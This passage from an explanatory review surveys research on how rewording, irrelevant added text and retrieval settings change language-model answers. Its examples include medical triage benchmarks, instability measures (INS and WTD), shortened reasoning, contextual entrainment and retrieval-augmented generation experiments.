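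MedGemma's small average changes are also weaker evidence of stability than they seem, because gains and losses cancel out. Its average change of −0.2 points on visits includes a fall of 5.5 points when GPT-4o removed the patient's gender and a rise of 2.5 points when the tone was uncertain.

### Other explanations for the models' changes

On visits, with the physicians' majority unchanged, DeepSeek lost 23.1 points when GPT-4o swapped the patient's gender, 23.7 when it removed the gender, 21.4 when it made the tone colourful and 21.8 when it made the tone uncertain. It would be odd for changed pronouns to do as much damage as a message full of hedges, so something common to all four rewrites might be responsible. The cause could be that GPT-4o reproduced the whole text each time, or that the researchers unknowingly ran the original and rewritten cases differently. The benchmark has no neutral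 version in which GPT-4o copied or lightly rephrased the case without changing gender or tone. Such a version would have helped to separate these explanations.

GPT-4o's results are easier to interpret. On the same question, it lost about 3 points from each gender change and 8 to 9 from each tone change, roughly as expected if tone matters more. However, GPT-4o was reading text it had written itself, which may have made the task easier or harder than reading real patients' messages. Some of the writing is also unnatural. The example of colourful tone that the researchers gave GPT-4o to imitate begins "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze", which few patients would write.

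The yes-or-no questions miss some changes in advice. If a physician or a model moved from "see someone this week" to "see someone today", the answer on whether the patient needs a visit would still be "yes". Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that agreement between physicians on a yes-or-no question therefore doesn't prove that two messages are medically equivalent. An appendix attributes the remaining changes entirely to how the case is written, but the more cautious reading in the limitations section is safer.

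The evidence for a bias against women is weak. MedGemma was 8.5 points less accurate on visits by patients who were originally female than on visits by those who were originally male. Swapping the patients' genders in the text narrowed the gap to 5.5 points. If words such as "she" had caused the gap, the swap should have reversed it. The women's cases were probably harder for MedGemma for some other reason, although gender may account for part of the gap.

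### Other experiments with reworded cases

*Sense and Sensitivity* grew out of a smaller experiment, reported in *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-4 and three other models on 800 versions of 200 cases, with the same three questions. The human readers were 36 medical students instead of physicians, and Llama-3-8B changed the gender and tone. The researchers concluded that the models were more sensitive than people to both kinds of change. Because both studies reached this conclusion with different models rewriting the cases, it is less likely that the way GPT-4o rewrites text explains the whole result.

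But MedPerturb's measure of stability suited this purpose poorly. It used mutual information, which is how much knowing the answer to the original case helps predict the answer to the rewritten one. Mutual information is always low when answers hardly vary, and the models almost never recommended self-care. Suppose a model recommends self-care for two patients in 100 and gives exactly the same answers after a rewrite. It scores only 0.14 bits. A group of students who recommend self-care for half the patients, and then change 20% of their answers evenly in both directions, scores 0.28 bits. The students would look more stable, although only they changed any answers. The later benchmark avoided this problem by scoring each answer against a correct one.

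MedPerturb also tested a change that affected people more than models. GPT-4 turned exam cases into conversations between a simulated doctor and patient, then summarised the patient's replies. The students recommended self-care over 30% more often from the summaries than from the original cases, while the models' overall recommendations barely changed. If the summaries had lost important symptoms, the students were right to advise differently, and the models' consistency would be a fault.

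Researchers can also check that a rewrite keeps the medical meaning before they test a model on it. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, had GPT-4o-mini write ten versions of each of 200 medical exam questions, for example by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. They then used three programs to test whether each version and its original implied each other, and kept the versions that passed with at least two of the programs. Two language models and a clinician checked the remaining versions, which left 1,761 of the 2,000.

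Sixteen small open models, with up to 8 billion parameters, changed their answer on 7% to 17% of these rewrites on average. On 15% to 37% of questions, at least one version turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. As with the search over formats, testing more versions would raise these figures. Recasting the question was among the most disruptive changes. Everyday language was also disruptive, while expanding an abbreviation usually had little effect.

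Medical training did not reliably help. A biomedical version of Qwen3-8B had the lowest share of questions with such a change on one question set (18%) and the highest on the other (37%). Compressing the models to save memory caused some of the instability. On one question set, Llama-3.1-8B's share was 12% at full precision and 20% after compression. The models answered without random sampling, but Alkaeed and colleagues graded them by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, which can exaggerate the effect of wording.

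Exam questions may still understate how much wording affects triage, because advice on what to do can vary more than the diagnosis. In *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models*, Harada (2026) gave three open models six invented emergency cases, using 21 versions of the prompt that differed in features such as politeness, urgency and intended audience. Each model assigned probabilities to ten diagnoses and eight actions, such as giving oxygen or moving the patient to intensive care. The probabilities for actions shifted more than those for diagnoses under every combination of model and general instructions. By the last stage of a case, the preferred action differed from the one under the neutral prompt in 25% to 58% of comparisons. Harada did not assess whether the actions were correct. Some prompts also gave the model a reason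 to act differently, such as those that changed how much risk to accept.

### Results from newer models

The five models in *Sense and Sensitivity* date from 2024 and 2025, and hospitals can now use much stronger ones. There is some evidence that newer models are more consistent. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that read both images and text, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The models had to classify each of 1,000 chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, and the researchers worded the request in four ways: as a plain question, as step-by-step instructions to an assistant, as a formal request for a radiology opinion and as a checklist.

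Fleiss' kappa measures how well a model's answers to the four wordings agree. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In an experiment on conflicts between image and text, GPT-5 scored 0.753 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.762. In another, which added older reports about the patient, they scored 0.947 and 0.964. For yes-or-no answers, the chance that two wordings give different results is at most (1 − kappa) / 2, which is about 12% for these two models in the first experiment and 3% in the second. The weakest model, Janus-Pro-7B, scored 0.046 and 0.240. GPT-5 ran at its default temperature, so some of its disagreement may be sampling variation.

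These figures concern the wording of a clinician's request, so they don't show how GPT-5 would respond to an anxious patient. The task was also unusual because the accompanying text often revealed the answer. GPT-5 scored 83% with the text alone, the same as with text and image together. When Restrepo and colleagues replaced the text with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis, its accuracy fell to 18%. When they replaced the image instead, 82% of its answers still matched the original diagnosis. A model that mostly follows the text can answer four versions of a question consistently without properly examining the X-ray.

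Some newer models may also be less prone to recommending too much care. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended more urgent care than necessary in 5.3% of its responses and less than necessary in 4.7%. Grok 4.1 recommended too much care in 7.3% of its responses and too little in 13.3%. However, heise online's *ChatGPT Health* reports that ChatGPT Health, the consumer product OpenAI launched in January 2026, recommended a doctor's visit in almost 65% of the cases that patients could safely have monitored at home. That percentage covers only mild cases, while the figures for ChatGPT-5.5 and Grok 4.1 cover all responses, so they are not directly comparable.

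*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, tested 60 versions of 30 scenarios under 16 conditions each. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. According to the abstract, which Medical Brief reproduces, race and sex had no significant effect, though the data could not rule out differences large enough to matter. When family or friends played down the symptoms, the odds of a different recommendation in borderline cases rose by a factor of 11.7 (plausible range 3.7 to 36.6), and most changes were towards less urgent care. OpenAI replied that the test does not fully reflect how people are meant to use the product, according to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*

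A relative's opinion changes the content of a message as well as its tone. Like "probably nothing" in the message about the swollen calf, it may deserve some weight, though perhaps much less than ChatGPT Health gave it. Researchers would have to show physicians the same cases with and without the remark to find out how much weight it deserves.

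## How irrelevant text changes individual answers

A model often receives a question in its original wording along with unrelated text. For example, the hospital's assistant might receive the message about the swollen calf after a leaflet on visiting hours and an earlier exchange about parking. Zhang and colleagues measured how irrelevant text affects eight models' answers. Average accuracy usually changed little, but the chance of a correct answer rose or fell sharply on some questions.

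### The experiment with made-up words

Zhang and colleagues built the added text from random strings of three to eight letters, such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", excluding any that occur in English. They joined these strings into ten texts of 10,000 tokens each and placed one before the question as a separate message.

The 1,690 questions came from four benchmarks, with 500 each from MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult questions written by experts) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions), and 190 from GPQA Diamond. Every model answered every question 20 times without added text and twice after each of the ten texts. The models ran with reasoning turned off or, if that was not possible, at the lowest available reasoning effort.

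### How INS and WTD work

Let s<sub>i0</sub> be the model's chance of answering question i correctly without added text, and s<sub>ij</sub> its chance after text j. With M texts, the average change for that question is

Δ<sub>i</sub> = (1/M) Σ<sub>j</sub> s<sub>ij</sub> − s<sub>i0</sub>.

Instability (INS) is the average size of this change over all N questions, ignoring its direction:

INS = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> |Δ<sub>i</sub>|.

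Worst-tail degradation (WTD) covers only the K% of questions with the largest falls. If m is that number of questions, rounded up, then

WTD = −(1/m) Σ Δ<sub>i</sub>, summed over those m questions.

Zhang and colleagues set K to 10. The following invented example has only four questions, so it uses the worst quarter instead.

| Question | Chance without added text | Chance with added text | Change | Size of change |
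|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.2 |

Average accuracy is 65% with and without the added text, so the mean change is 0. But INS is 0.2 and the worst-quarter degradation is 0.4, so someone who looked only at average accuracy would wrongly conclude that the added text had no effect.

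INS can also hide some instability, because it averages the changes across the ten texts before dropping the sign. If five texts raised the chance of a correct answer by 0.3 and the other five lowered it by 0.3, the question would add nothing to INS. This variation would still matter to a visitor to the hospital's website, whose answer is influenced by only one set of surrounding text.

Sampling variation inflates both measures, and Zhang and colleagues subtracted a large amount for it. GPT-5.5's raw INS on MMLU-Pro was 4.6%, of which they attributed 2.2 points to chance. Its raw WTD was 20.6%, of which 10.6 points would be expected just from picking the worst tenth of a set of noisy results.

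The subtraction probably removes too much, so the corrected figures below are more likely to be too low than too high. If a model's true chance of answering a question correctly falls by 40 points, sampling variation will make the measured fall too large about as often as too small. It adds nothing on average, but the correction still deducts something. For example, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b lost 2.1 points of average accuracy on GPQA but had a corrected INS of only 1.2%, although a true INS can never be smaller than the size of the mean change. Zhang and colleagues also calculated WTD a second way, using half of the runs to pick the worst tenth of questions and the other half to measure how far those questions fell. This gave a higher figure for 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark.

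### Stable averages and unstable answers

Average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in 21 of the 32 combinations. The table gives the results for two of the benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Model | GPQA: mean change | GPQA: INS | GPQA: WTD | SimpleQA: mean change | SimpleQA: INS | SimpleQA: WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
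| GPT-5.4 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 | +0.4 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 | −0.7 | 3.1 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 | −0.4 | 4.7 | 20.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 | −0.5 | 1.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 | −2.0 | 7.0 | 34.4 |

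GPT-5.5 was the most consistently stable of the models that ran without reasoning, with an INS of at most 4.9% and a WTD of at most 12.2% on any benchmark. Mistral Large 3 had a WTD of 53.2% on GPQA, which means that its chance of answering correctly fell by an average of 53.2 percentage points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. Its average accuracy on GPQA fell by only three points. INS adds gains and losses together, while the change in average accuracy is the difference between them, so the two figures imply losses of about seven points and gains of about four, averaged over all the questions.

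Average accuracy did change in a few cases. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 8.5 points higher on GPQA after thousands of meaningless words, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 5.9 points lower on SimpleQA. DeepSeek's INS on SimpleQA was 6.9%, so nearly all of its changed answers went from right to wrong, and an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed the problem.

A model can also have a low INS because it answered few questions correctly to begin with. GPT-4.1 had an INS of only 1.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, but it originally answered just 3.8% of the questions correctly.

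To identify the kinds of mistakes, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare GPT-5.4's right and wrong answers to questions whose accuracy changed by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, 62% of the newly introduced errors were calculation slips. One question asked for 22 / 2 + 9. In both published answers, GPT-5.4 began by choosing option A, which it gave as 19. Without the added text, it then worked out the sum, got 20 and switched to the correct option. With the added text, it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19 and kept its first choice. The added text helped on another question, which asked which of several vowels has no vertical axis of symmetry. GPT-5.4 originally chose Z, which is not a vowel, but correctly chose E when the made-up words were added.

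### Which questions change

The changes for one model barely predict the changes for another. Averaged across pairs of models, the correlation between their changes on each question was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. Of the 50 MMLU-Pro questions on which one model lost the most, about eight were typically also among the 50 on which another lost the most, compared with about five expected by chance.

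The affected questions really do differ from model to model. Noisy measurements can hide a real correlation between models, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether each model's own changes were repeatable. They randomly split each model's runs into two halves and compared the changes in each. The average correlation between halves was 0.73 on MMLU-Pro. At that reliability, a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have appeared as at least 0.22.

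A hospital therefore can't draw up a list of fragile questions using one model and rely on it after switching to another. Looking for badly written questions wouldn't help much either. Three language models flagged questions that were ambiguous or left out necessary information, but these flags did not predict how much GPT-5.4's accuracy changed. The model's own uncertainty was somewhat more useful. Its accuracy tended to change more on questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong without added text (a correlation of 0.21), but this uncertainty did not predict whether accuracy would rise or fall.

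### The length and type of the added text

Even 10 tokens of made-up words caused some instability on MMLU-Pro, and longer texts generally caused more. GPT-5.4's WTD kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's stopped growing after 100. Length also affected which answers changed. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. A model could therefore answer a question correctly in a test with short added text but get it wrong after a long conversation.

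For more realistic tests, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 random tokens, ordinary web pages, and conversations in which it had already answered 20 unrelated questions from the same benchmark. All of these caused instability, and the conversations had the highest INS on both benchmarks. This is a concern for chat products that send earlier turns with every message. Made-up words had the highest WTD on MMLU-Pro but the lowest on SimpleQA, so they are not a reliable worst case. The questions affected by different types of text overlapped only partly, with average correlations of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA.

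The conversations are less clearly irrelevant than the random letters. Twenty answered questions show the model what an answer should look like, like the examples in a few-shot prompt, so some of the changes they cause may be reasonable.

### Training can make instability worse

OLMo 3 is an open model family whose developers released copies from many stages of training. Zhang and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version on MMLU, an older and easier relative of MMLU-Pro. INS and WTD emerged during the first stage of training, as the model became able to answer the questions. Both rose substantially during post-training, which turns a model that merely continues text into an assistant. They rose when the developers trained the model on example answers, and rose substantially again when the developers trained it to prefer better answers to worse ones.

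Other model families show the same pattern. The post-trained version of Qwen3.5-9B had a WTD of 21.3%, compared with 13.7% for the base model, although their accuracy was nearly the same. For Gemma 4 12B, WTD rose from 24.5% in the base model to 40.7% in the post-trained version. Gemma's accuracy also rose by 20 points, which gave it more correct answers to lose, so some of the increase in WTD may not reflect greater sensitivity.

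These experiments used small models and added only 1,000 tokens of text. They also measured the probability of the correct answer letter instead of grading written answers, so their figures are not comparable with those in the table. They still suggest that the same change by a developer can raise a model's benchmark score and make the model less stable.

### What more reasoning repairs

GPT-5.4 chose "A" in the arithmetic example before doing the sum. Letting a model reason before it answers helps considerably. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low sharply reduced both INS and WTD on MMLU-Pro and nearly closed the gap with GPT-5.5. Average accuracy rose from 81.2% to 87.9%. Asking GPT-4.1, which has no separate reasoning mode, to think step by step reduced its INS on MMLU-Pro from 4.3% to 1.3% and its WTD from 19.7% to 6.4%.

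The main results therefore probably overstate the instability of models that reason by default, as many now do. The results are more relevant to products that turn reasoning down to save time or money.

Raising reasoning effort from medium to high did not reduce WTD for either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At high effort, GPT-5.4's calculation errors had largely disappeared, but it still sometimes applied the wrong rule or answered the wrong question. Reasoning also helped less with factual questions. On SimpleQA, thinking step by step reduced GPT-4.1's WTD only from 11.8% to 7.6%, perhaps because reasoning lets a model recheck a sum but not work out a fact such as who finished second in a football group.

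### Irrelevant text can shorten the reasoning

The added text may also interfere with the model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models difficult problems alone, after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays, after an unrelated problem earlier in the conversation, and together with a second problem in the same message. The models nearly always reasoned less than when they were given the problem alone. With the Shakespeare extract, gpt-oss-120b's average reasoning on mathematics olympiad problems fell from 24,180 tokens to 11,876, and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. In repeated runs on 30 of the problems, accuracy dropped mainly on the medium and hard ones.

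Most of the reduction in text came after the model had found an answer. On an easier set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B wrote 12% less before its first candidate answer when it had read the extract, and 36% less afterwards, when it would normally check its work.

Irrelevant text at the start of a prompt can directly make Qwen3-32B stop reasoning sooner. Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that the model had almost finished, removed the last 64 tokens and had it write 64 new ones, with and without irrelevant text at the start of the prompt. The model ended its reasoning in 46% of cases with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text and in 21% without. Because the reasoning up to that point was identical, the difference can't be due to the model having written more confident reasoning that needed less checking.

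Shorter reasoning does not always reduce accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest drop in reasoning length, 74%, when it answered GPQA questions after an unrelated problem, but its accuracy fell by less than one point. Restoring the length doesn't fully restore accuracy either. After Rodionov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on examples with irrelevant text, it reasoned for almost as long with such text as without it. Its accuracy was still lower with 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare (93.8%) than without them (96.1%).

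The researchers also added the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again" to Gemma 4 31B's reasoning on the olympiad problems. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the Shakespeare extract still in place, and to 71.8% when they removed the extract before the model continued. The model scored 72.7% when given only the problems. The extract seems to have made the checks less effective as well as less frequent.

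Shortened reasoning can't explain most of the results in Zhang and colleagues, because the models did little or no reasoning to begin with. Even when GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did reason, the amount hardly changed. At high effort, GPT-5.4 used 486 reasoning tokens on average without the made-up words and 536 with them, and GPT-5.5 used 522 and 516, yet the answers to some questions still got much worse. Shortened reasoning also doesn't obviously explain the large gains, except perhaps where longer reasoning would have led a model to abandon a correct answer. Rodionov and colleagues do not identify what inside the model causes the shortening.

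### Copying words from the context

Another possible cause is contextual entrainment, a language model's tendency to give a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in its context. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated it in *Llama See, Llama Do* with simple factual prompts such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are". They placed a related fact, an unrelated fact, a false statement or a single random word before each prompt. Even the random word "Promotion" became a more probable answer. The probability of such words typically started between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 and could rise by a factor of 10 to 100.

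An increase of that size often leaves the answer unchanged. In a test on capital cities, a misleading city rose from an average rank of 1,757th among the possible next tokens to 38th, while the correct city stayed first. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. Related text sometimes helped. Llama-3.1-8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football", but adding a sentence that said Russian is the main language of Russia moved it towards "Spanish".

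Niu and colleagues traced the effect to particular attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens. For capital cities, they found 36 such heads among the model's 1,024. Switching these off dropped the misleading city back to an average rank of 1,290th and did little harm to the model's other abilities. They concluded that each kind of fact has its own heads. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) found that this is only partly true. A single set of heads chosen using 19 kinds of relation countered the distraction about as well as sets chosen for each kind separately.

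In two studies, larger models were less prone to some forms of entrainment but more prone to others. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared older models with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest was about four times less susceptible to false statements than the smallest, but more than twice as susceptible to random words. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) compared models of different sizes from four somewhat newer families. The tendency to repeat a whole sentence from the context weakened with size, while the effect of the context on other answers grew.

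Entrainment poorly explains the effect of the made-up words, because they hardly overlap with any of the answers. If "grfogdm" becomes more probable, every real answer loses probability in the same proportion, so their order stays the same. Entrainment could contribute when the added text is a web page that names a wrong answer, or a conversation full of answer letters.

### Changes inside the model without copying

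Meaningless text can also alter a model's calculations directly. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, inserted long rows of slashes before mathematics questions, and the scores of six open models rose. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 72.3% to 74.6% on one set of problems. Each token of the question gives the slashes a little attention and, because the slashes are all alike, they push the model's internal values in roughly the same direction. As a result, fewer values in the next processing step are close to zero. Shi and colleagues obtained similar gains by shifting the near-zero values without any slashes, which supports their explanation.

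This shows how meaningless text can improve an answer, an effect that entrainment and shortened reasoning do not explain well. But the gains depended on the number and position of the slashes, and the theory does not predict which questions will get worse. Shifting the values directly also made little difference on tasks that mainly require knowledge, although made-up words changed many answers on SimpleQA.

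Added text might also take attention away from the question. A model divides a fixed amount of attention among all the tokens in its context, so every new token reduces the share left for the others. In Liu (2026), *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, five small models had to find a code number in a longer text. Neutral filler barely affected most of them, while sentences that gave a different number for the same code drew attention away from the right one and caused most of the errors. Random letters do not compete with a question this way. The distance added between tokens does not explain much either. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found losses even when the model could not attend to the added tokens, but those losses came with thousands of hidden tokens, whereas ten made-up words were enough to cause some instability.

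A simpler possibility is that any added text slightly disturbs the model's internal values, which can change the answer when two answers are almost equally likely. This would explain the changes in both directions, the differences between models and the link with uncertainty. It fits GPT-5.5 better than Mistral Large 3. If a question's chance of a correct answer starts near 50%, the odds need to shrink by a factor of only about 1.6 for it to fall by 12 points. A fall of 53 points, the average for Mistral's worst tenth on GPQA, requires the odds to shrink more than tenfold wherever the chance starts, which a slight disturbance would not cause.

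## How retrieval settings change answers

The made-up words in Zhang and colleagues' experiment were unrelated to the questions. Retrieved passages are harder for a model to ignore because software selects them for their similarity to the question. The hospital's software might add three or five passages from its leaflets to the message about the swollen calf, and the passages might be long or short. The model's advice may rightly change if the hospital revises a leaflet, but it may also change if an engineer alters only the number or length of the passages, even though the correct advice stays the same.

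### From leaflet to answer

Suppose one of the hospital's leaflets says, "If one leg swells within a day or two, see a doctor the same day." A typical retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system takes six steps to get this sentence to the model and use it, and each can fail.

Retrieval software splits every document into chunks, usually of a fixed number of tokens. An engineer sets the chunk length and decides whether neighbouring chunks overlap. A badly placed split can separate "see a doctor the same day" from the condition it applies to.

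**Embedding.** A small model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The choice of embedding model affects which chunks are retrieved. A passage can closely resemble a question without answering it, as a leaflet on swollen ankles in pregnancy would for this visitor.

The software embeds the visitor's question too, ranks the chunks by their similarity to it, and keeps the k most similar. If the right chunk ranks sixth and k is five, the model never receives it.

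Some systems then use a second program to rerank the results. Reranking can move the right passage up or down the list, or change nothing if the program measures similarity in much the same way as the search did.

During packing, the software combines the passages, question and instructions into one text. It drops or truncates whatever does not fit within the token budget.

**Generation.** The model writes its answer from the retrieved text packed into its prompt. It may overlook the right passage, rely on a wrong one or add a claim that isn't in the text.

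### A worked case with 56 runs

*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) varied several of these settings in a small system. The system answered the same 500 questions in each of 56 runs, searching 20,958 paragraphs from a public question-answering dataset. In 32 runs, Muthyam tried every combination of four chunk lengths, four values of k, and reranking on or off. In the other 24, Muthyam replaced some of the retrieved passages with random ones.

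Some answers were lost before any search took place, so no search method or language model could recover them. Splitting the text into chunks of 80 tokens removed the answers to 23 of the 500 questions, compared with 14 at 100 tokens, 9 at 120 and 3 at 140. The chunks did not overlap, and the software discarded any chunk of fewer than 20 tokens. A 95-token paragraph would therefore become one chunk of 80 tokens and one of 15, and the software would discard the second along with any answer in it.

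The table shows how the number of passages affected the results, averaged over chunk lengths and reranking. A "hit" means that at least one passage came from the right paragraph. F1 measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. If the correct answer is "Denver Broncos" and the model writes "Denver Broncos team", two of its three words are right and no correct word is missing, so F1 is 0.8.

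| Passages retrieved | Hit rate | Answer present in packed text | F1 | Average input, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.726 | 0.699 | 0.510 | 242 |
| 3 | 0.778 | 0.749 | 0.540 | 341 |
| 4 | 0.807 | 0.778 | 0.474 | 425 |
| 5 | 0.834 | 0.796 | 0.426 | 470 |

Retrieving more passages steadily improved the search's hit rate, but the answers got worse beyond three passages. An engineer who tuned this system by hit rate would have chosen five passages, which produced the worst answers.

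Reranking had little effect in Muthyam's tests. With 120-token chunks and three passages, every reported score was the same with and without it. The reranker used embedding similarity, as the search had, so it added little new information. Replacing retrieved passages with random ones had a larger effect. When Muthyam raised the chance of replacing each passage from 10% to 30%, the average F1 of four test configurations fell from 0.548 to 0.442.

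### Whether the length limit caused the fall

Muthyam suggests that the extra passages may have diluted the model's attention, introduced competing information or pushed the input past its length limit. The limit was probably a large part of the problem. The model was FLAN-T5-base, which is small and was released by Google in 2022, and the software cut every input at 512 tokens. The passages alone could take up about 452, leaving roughly 60 for the question, the labels and two sentences of instructions. The software also measured chunks with GPT-2's tokenizer, so a chunk could be longer than planned when FLAN-T5 tokenized it.

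The prompt put the passages first, then the question, then the instructions. The software library that Muthyam used cuts from the end by default, so an input slightly over the limit would lose the instructions, and a longer one would also lose part or all of the question. The model would then receive text that often contained the answer, but without the full question. This is an inference from the published settings, as Muthyam did not isolate the cause.

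The scores for individual configurations fit this explanation fairly well. With 120-token chunks, going from three passages to five raised the share of packed texts containing the answer from 76.6% to 81.8%, but F1 fell from 0.556 to 0.242. If reranking made no difference there either, this one chunk length accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in the average. Five 80-token chunks, which take up at most 400 tokens, had an F1 of 0.519 even when each passage had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one. If five passages were too many for the model, the shorter ones should have scored poorly too.

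With 140-token chunks, F1 rose from 0.322 with four passages to 0.524 with five, which is harder to explain because adding a passage should not reduce distraction. The answer also appeared in slightly fewer of the packed texts with five passages (80.4%) than with four (81.2%), so the software may have packed the passages differently, perhaps leaving more room for the question.

The peak at three passages is therefore weak evidence about how a model with a million-token window would behave. Better search could still lead to worse answers in such a model for other reasons, but establishing that would require evidence from stronger systems.

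### Medical questions with and without retrieval

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, traced evidence through each stage of a medical retrieval-augmented system. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with and without 16 retrieved passages. Each question had a list of "must-have" statements, the facts an adequate answer needs. Eighteen medical students, residents and fellows made 80,482 judgments about the passages, citations and answers.

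Only 21.8% of the passages supported any must-have statement, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 retrieved passages did. When one patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama included some of this material in its answer.

Fewer than half of the retrieved passages that the models cited were relevant, and GPT-4o cited only 48.5% of the relevant passages it received. In one answer, it called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that used that dose but did not examine its safety.

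With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that contained no factual error fell from 68% to 62%. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the difference is 12 answers out of 200 and annotators agreed only moderately about factual errors. The omissions are more informative. When the passages contained a must-have fact and GPT-4o cited one of them, its coverage of such facts rose from 63.7% without retrieval to 66.8% with it. When the passages contained the fact but GPT-4o cited none of them, coverage fell from 63.2% to 58.8%, so the model apparently left out facts it would have mentioned without the passages.

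A revised version of the study tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, with up to 32 passages. It compared conventional RAG with an enhanced version that searched with the model's own draft answer instead of the original question and used a filter trained on the experts' judgments to remove passages that seemed irrelevant. The table gives accuracy on 1,278 clinical cases published by the JAMA medical journals, averaged over eight specialties.

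| Model | No retrieval | Conventional RAG | Enhanced RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.5% | 64.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 71.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.4% | 80.4% | 84.4% |

GPT-5.4, the strongest model, lost the most from conventional retrieval. Chance could explain the small losses of the other three models, but GPT-5.4 also lost 2.6 points on a separate set of 2,374 exam questions (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.9). Truncation can't explain its losses, because 32 passages are far too short to fill its context window. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models already know most of what textbooks and published cases contain, so the passages add little and can still mislead.

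The number of passages also had a different effect here than in Muthyam's system. When Kim and colleagues varied it from 1 to 64 for the two Llama models, the gains from enhanced RAG generally grew with more passages, while those from conventional RAG stayed small. Retrieving more seems to help if something removes the irrelevant results. But searching with a draft answer can steer retrieval towards the draft's mistakes. In one child's case, the draft favoured parvovirus, so the system searched for evidence about that and missed the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis.

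### Where retrieval helps

Published cases are an unfavourable test for retrieval because hospitals mostly want it for information no model could have learned in training, such as their own protocols, last month's guideline or a patient's record. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation …* (Patel, Khand and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 clinical studies, 17 of which used retrieval alone. In tasks that required following a guideline, retrieval raised accuracy from 71.1% to 92.1% and from 78.9% to 94.7%. Gains were less consistent for larger models capable of reasoning.

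These figures probably overstate the benefit of retrieval somewhat. Patel and colleagues judged 25 of the 35 studies to be at high risk of bias. All four percentages also correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 38, so they may come from very small tests. Kim and colleagues have stronger evidence from 2,019 real dermatology consultations. Conventional retrieval added 8.2 percentage points to the share of cases in which Llama-3.1-8B's first diagnosis matched the hospital's, and enhanced retrieval added 10.5. The larger Llama model showed no clear gain from conventional retrieval but gained 5.3 points from enhanced retrieval.

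### Passages that do not contain the answer

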